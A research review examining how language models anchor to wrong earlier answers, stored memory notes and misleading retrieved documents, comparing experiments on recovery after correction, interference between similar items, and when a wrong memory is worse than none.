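In Nam and colleagues' tests, randomly chosen wrong options swayed the models' answers, but this does little to distinguish among the three explanations. The models did not know that the options were random, so on hard questions it could be reasonable to follow a user who seemed to know the answer.

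Reasonable trust explains less well why the random option gains influence when it is repeated as the model's own earlier answer. Identical replies could be a sign that the model was confident, but they add no new facts about the question. The training explanation directly predicts that repetition will increase the option's influence.

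## How can anchoring be told apart from forgetting?

A model that answers $55 again after a user objects to the pens subtotal may be anchored, or it may no longer have the items. Experimenters usually can't tell which from a single reply, so they have to change the context and see how often the model recovers.

Information loss is only one of the failures that people call "forgetting". In length-related decline, the items are still in the context, but the model uses them less well because the context has grown. In interference, the model returns a similar entry instead of the right one, such as the price of the pens on an older bill.

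The table shows what each explanation predicts for the recovery rate, the share of trials in which a correction leads the model to the true answer. The predictions follow from the definitions and are not measurements.

| Explanation | Add unrelated filler | Repeat the error | Name the wrong step | Remove the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | No change, or better | Worse | Better | Falls to zero |
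| Length-related decline | Worse | Slightly worse, as with any added text | Better only if it helps the model find the items | Falls to zero |
| Interference between similar items | Little change | Worse, but other similar values also do harm | Better if it makes clear which entry is meant | Falls to zero |
| Information loss | No change | No change | No change | Already gone |

The last column separates information loss from the other three problems but doesn't distinguish among those three. The rate can stay above zero if the answer is easy to guess. Anchoring and interference are the hardest pair to separate, since repeating the error should hurt under both. The wrong answers can help, because interference should spread them over several earlier entries rather than concentrate them on one value. A long conversation can have more than one of these problems at once.

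### The reclaim test

Kwon's "reclaim evaluation" covers all four columns. The first turn gives the model a bill and a note with a wrong subtotal. One, two, four or eight neutral turns follow, which use the wrong figure without recalculating it, such as a question about how much change the customer gets from $60. Kwon then gives one of two corrections. In the generic correction, Kwon says only that something above is wrong and asks the model to recheck. In the directed correction, Kwon names the pens subtotal but gives no value, so the model has to calculate it itself.

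In a second series, Kwon kept the commitment deep and put increasing amounts of unrelated filler between the error and the correction. Both series used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, on eight problems with three runs of each. The whole conversation stayed in context.

| Condition | Recovery, generic correction | Recovery, directed correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| 2 turns | 0.21 | 0.79 |
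| 4 turns | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 8 turns | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Deep commitment, no filler | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Filler distance 4 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Filler distance 8 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Filler distance 16 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

After eight turns, the generic correction worked in 1 of 24 trials, while the directed one worked in half. The model could therefore still do the calculation in many of the cases where the generic correction failed.

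With more filler, recovery after a generic correction rose from 0.17 to 0.50. Filler pushes the items further back, so if the model failed because it no longer made good use of them, more filler should have made recovery rarer. Kwon concludes that distance weakens the anchor.

However, filler also pushes the wrong total further back. If "forgetting" means that any earlier text loses influence with distance, the result fits forgetting in which the wrong total loses influence faster than the items, which is hard to distinguish from weakened anchoring. The result does count against the narrower idea that the model failed because it had forgotten the items.

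It's also unclear whether distance caused the improvement. Most of the improvement came with the first block of filler, and increasing the distance from 4 to 16 added only one more success in 24 trials. A change of subject may be enough to break the pattern of replies that reuse the wrong figure. To test this, Kwon could compare a short interruption with a long one, or use filler that stays on the subject of the bill.

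### How much weight can these numbers bear?

These results are only weak evidence of anchoring, although they point in the expected direction. Each cell contains 24 trials. If the trials were independent, 4 successes would be compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 36%, and 12 successes with a true rate between about 31% and 69%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each problem appears three times and the trials therefore aren't fully independent.

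Generic recovery also fluctuated with depth, going from 10 successes to 5, then up to 14 and down to 1. The rate was highest after four turns, so quoting only the fall from 0.42 to 0.04 makes the trend look smoother than it was. The content of particular follow-up turns may matter as much as their number.

The two series also have different baselines. With deep commitment and no filler, recovery was 0.17 after a generic correction and 0.62 after a directed one. After eight turns in the first series, it was 0.04 and 0.50. If the filler series also used eight turns, these pairs measure the same thing, and the three-trial gap in each roughly shows how much results vary by chance. The rise from 4 to 12 successes with filler is larger than that gap. But starting from the 1 success in the first series would make the effect of filler look even bigger, so it is best to compare cells only within a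 series.

Finally, Kwon reports both series only for this 8B model, and a related result suggests that stronger models may behave differently. When a note in a new conversation held the items along with the wrong subtotal and total, Llama gave the right answer after a directed correction in 61% of trials, and Grok 4.3 did so in all 24 of its trials. A strong model may show little anchoring on a bill this simple, at least once the user has named the mistake.

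### What changes when the source is gone

Within one conversation, the directed correction beat the generic one in every comparison, by 13 to 58 percentage points. Kwon then carried only a short note into a new conversation and varied how much of the bill it kept. When the note listed the items, Llama recovered after a directed correction in 61% to 82% of trials. When the note left them out, recovery fell to 1% or less (96 trials per condition), and a generic correction never worked. Grok 4.3's recovery rate also fell, from 100% to zero, when the items were left out.

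As Kwon says, the fall follows from the definition. The comparison between the two corrections is more useful. Naming the wrong step helps a model that has the items but isn't rechecking them, but not a model that has no items to recheck. Someone who can't inspect a model's context could therefore try both corrections and see whether naming the wrong step works better.

The sign of information loss is that both corrections fail, and equal results alone don't prove that the source is missing. When Kwon's notes kept the items and dropped the wrong total, both corrections worked about equally well, at 99% to 100%.

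Even then, the tester needs to know how often a guess would succeed. Kwon also used logic puzzles with three to five possible answers. When given a note that lacked most of the clues, Llama recovered in 16% of trials after a directed correction and 26% after a generic one. When given only the list of possible answers, it was right 17% of the time. The recovery rates are too close to 17% to show that Llama worked anything out from what was left in the note.

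### Interference between similar items

A model can also pick the wrong entry when everything it needs is in its context. Psychologists call this *proactive interference* when earlier information disrupts the recall of something newer, and *retroactive interference* when the reverse happens. If a patient's blood pressure readings are 120, 128 and 125, answering 120 when asked for the latest reading would be proactive interference, and answering 125 when asked for the first would be retroactive.

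*Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) was an early attempt to separate interference from decay in a language model. Recall declined slowly as more material came between an item and the question, but it declined much more when that material interfered with the item.

Wang and Sun (2025) tested proactive interference in *Unable to Forget*. Their prompt is a stream of entries, such as "visual art: Braque" and "tools: plunger", that updates the value of each of 46 categories 3 to 400 times. The model then has to give the latest value in every category. This is always the category's last entry, so there is little doubt about where to look.

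Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by a similar number of points. Wang's project page gives the example of GPT-4.1, which scored 100% at 2 updates, 82% at 12 and 25% at 400. Its accuracy dropped by about 7 points per doubling between 2 and 12 updates, and by about 11 between 12 and 400.

More updates also make the prompt longer, so this result alone can't separate interference from length. Wang and Sun therefore kept the stream at 46 categories with a fixed number of updates each, and changed only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was nearly perfect when it had to report two categories and below 5% when it had to report all 46. The input was the same length in both cases, so length can't explain the drop.

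This control shows less about interference than Wang and Sun suggest. The number of outdated values in the prompt was also the same in both cases, so the drop can't come from adding more of them. Wang and Sun think the categories compete for a limited capacity to resist interference. But giving 46 answers in one reply may also be harder than giving two, for reasons that have little to do with similar items.

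The wrong answers are better evidence. With few updates, they were mostly earlier values from the right category, often from just before the final entry. As updates accumulated, the wrong answers came from further back, and with the most updates, the models increasingly gave values that had never appeared. Apart from these invented values, the errors were text still in the context, which would not be expected if the models had simply lost track of the category.

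An instruction to "forget all the previous updates" to a category improved accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and it made errors cluster on the values just before the instruction. Wang and Sun got a large improvement by adding a fake exchange near the end of the stream. In it, the user asked for the current values, the assistant gave some, and the user started a new list. With this reset, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45.

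The reset left all the old values in place and made the prompt slightly longer, so neither length nor information loss can explain the errors it prevented. As in Kwon's filler result, a break in the conversation reduced the influence of what came before it.

### Asking for the first value or the last

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used a stricter control. They gave 39 models the same kind of stream and asked for either the first value in each category or the latest. Only the question changed, so the length and the similar items were the same in both conditions. If length or similar items reduced recall equally across the whole prompt, the two questions would be equally hard.

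All 39 models were more accurate on the first value than on the latest. With 50 values per category, average accuracy on the first value was 96%. With 300 values, it fell to 25%, compared with 3% for the latest value. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable tests, with new information disrupting the old.

Asking for the latest value instead of the first also changed the mix of errors. When the model got the latest value wrong, it gave another value from the right category in 56% of cases and no value in 42%. When it got the first value wrong, the shares were 46% and 51%. Under 1% of errors in either condition were values that had never appeared, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and Sun's finding that invented values become common at high levels of interference.

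The two studies also disagree about which old values models give instead of the latest one. In Chattaraj and Raj's data, with three values per category, wrong answers tended to come from early in the sequence. Wang and Sun found that with few updates, wrong answers tended to be the entries just before the last. A pull towards the first value looks more like anchoring, while confusing neighbouring entries looks more like losing one's place in a list.

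Because the prompts are identical, total length cannot explain the difference between the questions, but position could. The first values are at the start of the prompt, and models may give the start extra weight whatever it contains. These values may also be easier to find, because the stream seems to open with all 46 in a block, while the latest values are scattered among other updates. Putting unrelated text at the start and gathering the final values into a block would test both possibilities.

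The scores for individual models should be read with some caution. Chattaraj and Raj summarise each model's accuracy by the area under its curve, with a maximum of about 188. The reasoning model o1 scored 186.4 on first values and only 22.0 on latest values. A model would score 22.0 if it were perfect with 3 values per category and got everything wrong with 10 or more. That drop seems too abrupt for interference that builds up gradually, so o1 may have had some other problem with the task, such as the format of its answers.

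GPT-5 and o1, at the top of the table, have the same first-value score, which is also odd because GPT-5's accuracy at 300 values was 38% and o1's was 100%. If the two models were equally accurate everywhere else, GPT-5's score should be about 5 points lower than o1's.

Chattaraj and Raj also report that model size predicts recall of the first value but not of the latest one. The evidence for this is much weaker than for the basic asymmetry, because they use estimated sizes for commercial models and list GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano at the same 2.5 trillion parameters.

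### Is it forgetting if the model can still recall the item?

Many studies use the word "forgetting" for any loss of performance over a conversation. *RefuteBench 2.0* (2025), for instance, measured how well models followed a user's correction before and after two further corrections. GPT-4o's translation score fell from 4.76 to 4.32, which the paper calls forgetting. But the later corrections made the conversation longer and gave the model new instructions to follow, so the drop could come from length or from competition between the corrections. Replacing the two later corrections with unrelated messages of the same length would help to tell these causes apart.

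One useful check is whether a cue brings the missing item back. In *Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in LLMs*, Li and Wang had models elaborate on one of several related items in the context. Later recall of the other items fell by 11 percentage points in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 25 points in the 72-billion-parameter version. A single prompt to list every item by name reversed the drop. The items can't have been lost, since they were in the context the whole time and the models could use them again after the prompt.

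Giving the item names before the elaboration instead of after it didn't help. In the larger model, giving them afterward recovered 98% of the deficit, while giving them beforehand recovered none. The names were the same in both cases, so the difference came from timing. This fits suppression better than information loss, but it isn't evidence of anchoring, because no wrong value was involved.

Disregarding information can also be a skill. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, define "in-context forgetting" as discarding interfering information while keeping what is useful. Their benchmark, ICF-Bench, contains about 2,000 multi-turn dialogues. Models did well when there was nothing to disregard but struggled when there was. Models with better memory when nothing had to be disregarded weren't reliably better when something did.

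The condition without interference makes it unlikely that the models were simply bad at remembering dialogues. Length also seems unlikely to be a general explanation, because its effect differed between scenarios. But the benchmark's results don't separate anchoring from interference, since a model could keep using an outdated statement for either reason.

### A counter that follows its own last value

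The studies so far mostly give a model one score per answer, which can hide which part of a task went wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored three parts of the same task separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed 400 short records one at a time. For each, it had to write the number of records so far, add two integers, and say whether it had seen the record's code before. Its replies, including the wrong ones, stayed in the context.

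Over 20 runs, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Its error rate on the local work, such as the additions, stayed roughly level, although Serval's data can't rule out that it doubled. The model clearly got worse at recognizing repeated codes. It wrongly reported a new code as a repeat once in 3,860 opportunities in the first half, and 39 times in 3,740 in the second. These false alarms look like interference from the growing list of codes, but the context was also longer by then, and the design can't separate the two effects. The separate scores do rule out a general decline that affects every part of the task equally.

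To test anchoring directly, Serval then changed the counter in the model's latest reply at about step 100 to 10 more than the true value and let the run continue. In all 20 runs, the model carried on from the wrong number and was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. A conversation of the same length without the planted error produced no counting mistakes, so length can't be the cause. When each later message began with the correct count, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in every run. Sinha and colleagues also rewrote earlier replies to separate the effect of errors from that of length when they tested the running total.

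All the earlier records were still in the context, so the model could in principle have counted them again. But adding 1 to the last number is the sensible way to do the task, and more or less what the instructions require. The result shows that the counter depends on the value in the history. It does not show, as Kwon's bills do, that the model chose a wrong value over an easy recalculation. Serval claims only the behaviour, not any particular mechanism.

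Irrelevant text had the opposite effect from the one in Kwon's experiment. When Serval put a block of unrelated prose and invented codes before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs. The local work was affected far less, if at all. The blocks didn't build up, because each one appeared only with the current message, and they made the prompt only about 14% longer at step 100.

That much extra length could still matter, since Serval cites earlier work in which even added whitespace lowered performance. Serval tested this by keeping the irrelevant blocks and adding either the correct count or neutral text of the same length. Over 200 steps, the counter failed in none of the 20 runs with the correct count and in 19 of those with the neutral text. Length therefore can't explain why the reminder worked, although the reminder differed from the neutral text in wording as well as content.

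In both experiments, the unrelated text seems to have weakened the link between the model's next answer and its previous one, which may be why filler helped in Kwon's and did harm in Serval's. On Kwon's bills, the previous answer was wrong and the model could recalculate from the items. Serval's model needed its previous answer, which was right before the filler was added. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments differ in the model, the task and the position of the filler. If it is right, adding filler is a reliable test for anchoring only when the model has another way to reach the answer.

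## When is a wrong memory worse than an empty one?

A wrong memory is worse than an empty one when it leads a model to give a wrong answer where it would otherwise have said that it didn't know. Kwon tested this for memories that keep only a conclusion. Neither the wrong memory nor the empty one contains the source, so the comparison depends on whether the model states a wrong total or declines to answer.

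The model starts a new conversation with either a blank note or one that gives only the wrong conclusion, such as "You concluded the total before tax was $55." The user then says that the pens subtotal is wrong and asks for the corrected total, without mentioning any prices, quantities or earlier total. Kwon ran each of 32 bills three times per condition, for 96 trials in each, and scored the value on the model's final answer line.

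With the empty memory, Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 declined to answer in every trial. With the wrong conclusion, Llama gave a wrong total in 17% of trials and Grok in 57%. Every wrong total Grok gave was the one in the note.

This mistake is odd because, if the user is right about the pens and the rest of the bill is correct, $55 is the one total that can't be right. Even a model that reasonably relied on its notes would have to discard this one, unless there was some reason to think the note was more reliable than the user.

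Kwon then ran the same comparison on six more models. The last column shows how many of the wrong answers in the first column matched the stored total.

| Model | Wrong answers, conclusion-only memory | Wrong answers, empty memory | Matched the stored total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 86% | 3% | 45% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0% | 59% |
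| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | – |

No model did better with a wrong conclusion in memory than with an empty memory, and four did worse. But anchoring explains only part of the increase in wrong totals for DeepSeek Chat. With the wrong conclusion in memory, it gave a wrong total in 86% of trials, compared with 3% when the memory was empty. The wrong total was the stored one in about 39% of all trials and a different one in about 47%. The stored conclusion seems to have made DeepSeek more willing to answer, even with a number that wasn't in it. For Qwen, nearly all of the increase came from the stored total.

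The figure for GPT-4o mini is doubtful. Kwon reports 0% in the comparison of eight models, but in a footnote reports 29% at temperature 0.7 (a setting for how randomly the model picks tokens) and 0% at temperature 0. Kwon also writes that the model abstained at 0.7, which conflicts with the footnote. If 29% is right, five of the eight models did worse with the wrong conclusion.

This matters for Kwon's claim that the split follows vendor rather than model size, because GPT-4o mini is the only small model that abstained. The claim that capability doesn't guarantee abstention is better supported, since Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek Chat are much stronger than Llama 3.1 8B and gave more wrong answers. The wrong-answer rates of zero are also imprecise. GPT-5.4 and the Claude models ran deterministically, so repeating a bill adds almost no information, and no wrong answers on 32 bills is compatible with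 a true rate of up to about 9%.

### When the answer has to be a number

The models in this comparison replied in ordinary text, so they could always decline. Software that calls a model often requests structured data with named fields instead. Kwon repeated the test on six models with two kinds of answer field. The optional field accepted either a number or "INSUFFICIENT", and the required field accepted only a number.

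| Model | Text: wrong answer | Optional field: wrong answer | Required field: stored total | Required field, empty memory: same total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 48% | 49% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 72% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 85% | 0% |

The optional field eliminated Grok's wrong answers but made Llama's more frequent. How often a model repeats a wrong conclusion depends heavily on the reply format, so readers shouldn't treat 17% or 57% as a fixed property of either model.

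When the field was required, the models returned the stored total in 49% to 100% of trials, including the four that had always abstained in ordinary text. The 0% in the last column is less informative, because a model with an empty memory could return $55 only by a lucky guess. It confirms that the stored total came from the note, but it doesn't show that the models did better without the note, because an invented total is wrong too.

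By some measures the stored total of $55 is better than a blind guess, since it is only $9 away from the true $46 and a guess could be wrong by any amount. Kwon replies that an inherited error is systematic, so it carries through later steps consistently. It is probably also harder to notice. Someone checking the accounts might question a $900 bill for notebooks and pens, but not one for $55.

The clearest evidence of harm in this condition comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6. With an empty memory, it declined to answer half the problems, even though the field required a number. With the wrong conclusion in memory, it returned the stored total every time. So in about half the trials, the note replaced an abstention with a wrong answer.

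### Booking times and hedged answers

Kwon also used 30 real conversations from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues in which people book restaurants, trains and taxis. In each one, the user had stated a time. The conclusion-only memory kept a booking confirmation in which Kwon had replaced the time with a plausible wrong one, and the empty memory kept no time. The user then said that the time was wrong and asked for the right one. Each condition had 90 trials.

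Llama 3.1 8B gave a wrong time in 59% of trials with the wrong confirmation and 27% of trials with the empty memory. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 49% and 0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained in every trial of both kinds. Opus had never given a wrong total on the shopping bills when it was free to decline, so a model that abstains on one task may not abstain on another.

However, every Opus reply that gave a time included a warning that it was unverified. Kwon counts these replies as wrong answers because software that reads only the answer line would take the time and ignore the warning. Some software would, but in the example Kwon quotes, "ANSWER: 19:15 (unverified)", the warning is on the answer line itself. A person would see it, and a program designed to read only a time might reject the reply. If hedged answers count as abstentions, Opus's rate falls from 49% to 0%, and Llama is the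 only one of the three models that could still show an effect.

The notes in all these tests came from templates. In a more realistic test, Llama 3.1 8B summarised sessions of about 25 turns, in which a dull detail such as a rate or an exemption determined an amount of money. Shorter summaries tended to lose that detail but keep a wrong amount from the session. GPT-4o mini then read the summary and repeated the wrong amount in up to 39% of trials, depending on the summary's length, but always abstained when the memory was empty. The test covered only one pair of models and three invented kinds of problem, but it shows that an ordinary request for a summary can produce a harmful note without an experimenter deciding what to leave out.

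### How much does the empty memory prove?

As Kwon acknowledges, a model with no items, prices or earlier total can do little except decline to answer. Its abstention therefore doesn't show that empty memories make models more careful in general.

The two notes also differ in more than the stored value. The conclusion-only note says that the model has already worked out a total, which might make the model more likely to give one. A third note could separate these influences by saying that the model had reached a total but that the figure was not saved. If DeepSeek Chat gave many wrong totals with that note as well, the mention of earlier work would be causing some of the harm.

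A wrong memory can't do much more harm on tasks where a model usually fails with an empty one. On tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, weak models often took a wrong action even with an empty memory (92% of the time for Llama 3.2 3B), and Kwon found no general disadvantage for the conclusion-only memory.

Kwon had planted all the errors described so far. When Llama 3.1 8B made its own mistakes on ten longer bills and Kwon stored the wrong totals without the items, the model abstained all ten times. Kwon concludes that planted errors are the harsher test. Ten trials are too few to show this, because Llama had repeated the stored total in only about 10% of trials with planted errors. If its own errors had the same effect, there would still be a 35% chance (0.9^10) of seeing no repeats in ten trials.

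A much larger experiment suggests that a model's own earlier error can lead it to answer wrongly where it would otherwise abstain. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave four open models research questions without documents and recorded their wrong answers. They then asked each question again, with the model's wrong answer placed in the conversation as its earlier reply ("The answer is …"). In one condition, the prompt also included on-topic documents that did not contain the right answer.

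Without the earlier reply, Gemma 4 31B abstained on 383 of these questions. With it, Gemma repeated its old wrong answer on 160 of them, gave a different wrong answer on 31, and abstained on 190 (the other two runs failed). Some of these answers might have changed on a second attempt anyway, since each condition ran only once. But Gemma's abstention rate over all its questions also fell by 32 percentage points, which chance variation in individual answers can't easily explain.

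Abstention fell by only 7 points for gpt-oss-120b, and Nemotron 3 Nano almost never abstained in any condition. The wording also mattered. When a user said they were "certain" of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it, gpt-oss-120b abstained 41 points more often than with no suggestion, and Qwen3.5 21 points more often. The request for confirmation may explain this, because a model can decline to confirm a claim without declining to answer the question. A memory note that begins "You concluded" is closer to the first wording, which lowered abstention.

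In Kwon's test with the bills, the user had just said there was a mistake, but nobody had objected to Gemma's earlier answers, so Gemma could reasonably have treated them as possibly right.

### How many notes can be wrong before keeping them stops paying?

Kwon's conclusion-only notes were all wrong, but most notes an assistant saves are probably right. A correct conclusion is useful even without its source, because it gives the user an answer that an empty memory couldn't. Whether to keep such notes therefore depends on how often they are wrong and how much harm a wrong answer does.

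Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. A share w of the notes are wrong. The model follows a note with probability f, whether the note is right or wrong, and otherwise abstains. With an empty memory it always abstains and scores 0. With the notes, its average score is

f × [(1 − w) × 1 − w × c] = f × [1 − w(1 + c)]

This is above zero when

w < 1 ÷ (1 + c)

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains (c = 1), keeping the notes raises the average score as long as fewer than half are wrong. If a wrong answer loses nine times as many (c = 9), fewer than one in ten notes can be wrong. The probability f changes the size of the gain or loss but not the threshold. For example, let f be 0.57, Grok's rate on the wrong notes, and let 20% of the notes be wrong. The average score is 0.57 × 0.6 = 0.34 when c is 1, and 0.57 × (−1) = −0.57 when c is 9.

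These two losses match a scoring scheme from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a mistake. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, uses a penalty of 1, while *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses 4 for systems that answer from retrieved documents. With a penalty of 4, notes are worth keeping if fewer than 20% are wrong.

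The calculation assumes that models follow right and wrong notes equally often. Kwon's data can't confirm this because they include no right notes. If a model follows right notes with probability r and wrong ones with probability s, the threshold becomes r ÷ (r + cs). For a model that follows 80% of right notes and 40% of wrong ones, the threshold at c = 9 would be about 18% wrong notes instead of 10%.

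It also assumes that an abstention is worth nothing, but a reply that the bill is no longer available to the model may prompt the user to paste it in again. If an abstention is worth a, the threshold falls to (1 − a) ÷ (1 + c). With a = 0.5, the threshold is 25% at c = 1 and 5% at c = 9.

What matters most, I would argue from these formulas, is the moment at which the model uses the note.

Notes that users dispute are much more likely to be wrong than notes in general. Suppose 5% of the stored totals are wrong, and users object to 80% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 notes, users then dispute 40 wrong totals and 19 right ones, so 68% of the disputed notes are wrong. That is above both thresholds, while 5% is below them, so the same note can be worth using for an ordinary question but not worth repeating after an objection. Kwon's test covers only cases where the user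 has objected, so it doesn't show that assistants should stop saving conclusions.

The share of wrong notes also depends on how the software stores them, because a correct note can go out of date. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) compared two stores that received identical facts. One used a key for each fact, and none of its 1,200 prompts contained an outdated value. The other ignored the keys, and 70.3% of its prompts contained an outdated value, usually next to the current one. The benchmark revises most of its facts by design, so 70.3% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

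An obsolete value can cause errors even when the current value is also in the prompt. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) kept the newer fact in the prompt and replaced an unrelated memory with an obsolete one of equal size. The prompt stated which fact was newer. Qwen2.5 answered all 74 questions correctly with the unrelated memory but only 33 with the obsolete one, and it gave the obsolete answer to the other 41. Qwen3 made nine such errors.

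In at least one of these questions, the "newer" fact was false in the real world (it named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*) and the obsolete one was true, so the models' training supported the obsolete answer. Training can't be the whole cause, since both models gave the newer answer when the obsolete memory was absent, but it may make the effect larger than it would be for a user's change of address.

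### Misleading documents compared with no documents

Research on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for documents and adds them to the prompt, makes the same comparison more broadly. Here the model may know the answer from training, so with an empty context it can answer correctly as well as abstain.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. They found that models abstained less when given documents, whether or not these were sufficient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, but GPT-4o's hardly changed (34.4% to 31.2%). Overall performance still improved, so fewer abstentions are not bad in themselves. When the context was insufficient, models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time, partly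 from their own knowledge and partly because an incomplete document can supply a missing step.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a later summary of this work, reports that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero, insufficient context is worse than none. Gemma can have answered at most 33.9% of questions correctly with insufficient context, so its score was at most about −32 points per 100 questions, while its score without context can't be below −10.2. The comparison may exaggerate the harm, because questions for which a search finds too little are probably harder than average.

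Insufficient documents lack the answer, while misleading ones point to a wrong answer. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge whether 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates were true or false. The documents were Reddit posts. The table shows accuracy (%) for five of the models.

| Model | No documents | One retrieved post | Five retrieved posts | Misleading posts only |
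|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 33.4 |

All eight models did best with no documents. The large losses in the last column come from posts that the researchers labelled misleading because they had already led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict. The claims in that column may also be harder than average, so the columns for retrieved posts are a better guide to ordinary use. One retrieved post lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points across the eight models, and five lowered it by up to 12. Reddit is also an unusually poor source for checking political claims, so these losses don't show that retrieval is harmful in general.

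A document can make a model less accurate even if everything in it is true. In *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026), a model had to cite the right provision of Polish law. It was correct 47.0% of the time with no context and 37.7% of the time when the prompt contained random articles from the right act. It got 46 questions right only without the articles and 18 right only with them. The articles were real law and looked plausible, but they were the wrong articles.

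Recent search agents show a larger loss. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed every document that supported the right answer from a search index and let six agents search what was left. On average, they answered 26.1% of questions correctly without searching and 6.2% with the depleted index. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. A question counted as correct if any of four attempts was right. These scores don't distinguish abstentions from wrong answers, so some of the drop may come from agents that declined to answer because they found no support for a guess. If errors carry a high penalty, declining could be an improvement.

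A wrong value usually does much less damage when the model also has evidence against it. When Pagadala and colleagues gave their models documents containing the right answer, a confident wrong reply earlier in the conversation lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points or less in three of the four models. The accuracy of the fourth model, Nemotron, fell from 73.2% to 57.2%.

*DRNOISE* (2026) shows that a false claim does much more harm when the model has to find that evidence itself. With all the original records in its prompt, GPT-5.4 answered 100 of 100 tasks correctly, and 91 when the prompt also contained a false summary. When it had to search for the records, it answered 81 correctly without the false claim and only 12 with it. The agent searched less deeply when the false claim was present, so it often settled on an answer before it had collected the records that contradicted the claim.

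## Can notes from past tasks make an agent worse than having no notes?

Notes from past tasks can make an agent perform worse than it would with no notes, even when every note is true. The largest effects come from tests that researchers built or selected to expose this harm. On a full set of ordinary web tasks, notes raised the average success rate by about two percentage points for one model and lowered it by about two for another.

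The stored totals in Kwon's comparison of wrong and empty memories were false, and anyone with the bill could have shown that. A true note can also do harm if an agent applies it where it doesn't belong. Suppose an agent has noted that a production system accepts readings only in XML, a format that wraps each value in labels. Later the user asks for one voltage as a plain number, for a quick check. Replying in XML would be a mistake, but checking the note against the facts would not reveal it.

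### True notes that don't fit the new task

The XML example comes from *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,050 cases that appeared in August. Each case starts with a conversation of 18 to 40 turns that establishes a rule, habit or belief and then moves on to other topics. The final question resembles the earlier topic, but a model can answer it without the conversation history.

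In 350 cases, the user has moved on to a task with different requirements. In another 350, a method that had worked repeatedly no longer works. In 150, the user has verbally abused the model over an answer that was wrong in one unusual situation but is right in the new one. The remaining 200 rely on a deliberately false premise, so they test the effect of false notes.

Some of the cases use the Game of 24. The history contains correct solutions that use only the four basic operations, such as (6 × 8) ÷ (8 − 6). The new numbers are 4, 1, 1 and 1, which can't make 24 that way. However, 4! (4 factorial, or 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) is 24, so 4! × 1 × 1 × 1 is a solution. Gemini 3 Flash found it without the history, but with the history it kept trying the basic operations.

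This failure is partly defensible. The usual rules allow only the four basic operations, and a history in which every solution follows those rules is some evidence that they still apply. Wang and colleagues reply that the model used a factorial when it had no history, but this shows only what it assumed before it saw the examples. The model's error on a second puzzle is harder to excuse. Given 0, 2, 2 and 8, the model with the history wrote that 8 × (2 + 2) − 0 is 24, when it is 32.

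The researchers compared no memory with the full conversation and with four systems that compress or organise it. GPT-5.2 graded the replies, usually on correctness, format, relevance and efficiency. The table shows average scores (%).

| Memory | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2 | 81.8 |
| Full conversation | 60.7 | 71.0 |
| LightMem | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| MemOS | 60.7 | 64.9 |
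| SimpleMem | 54.7 | 62.9 |
| EverMemOS | 71.2 | 66.5 |

Every strategy lowered the average. The false premises don't explain this, because Gemini's average still fell from 81.6% to at most 71.7% when those 200 cases were excluded. On the cases involving abuse, however, Qwen scored slightly higher with the full conversation than without it (90.3% against 87.2%).

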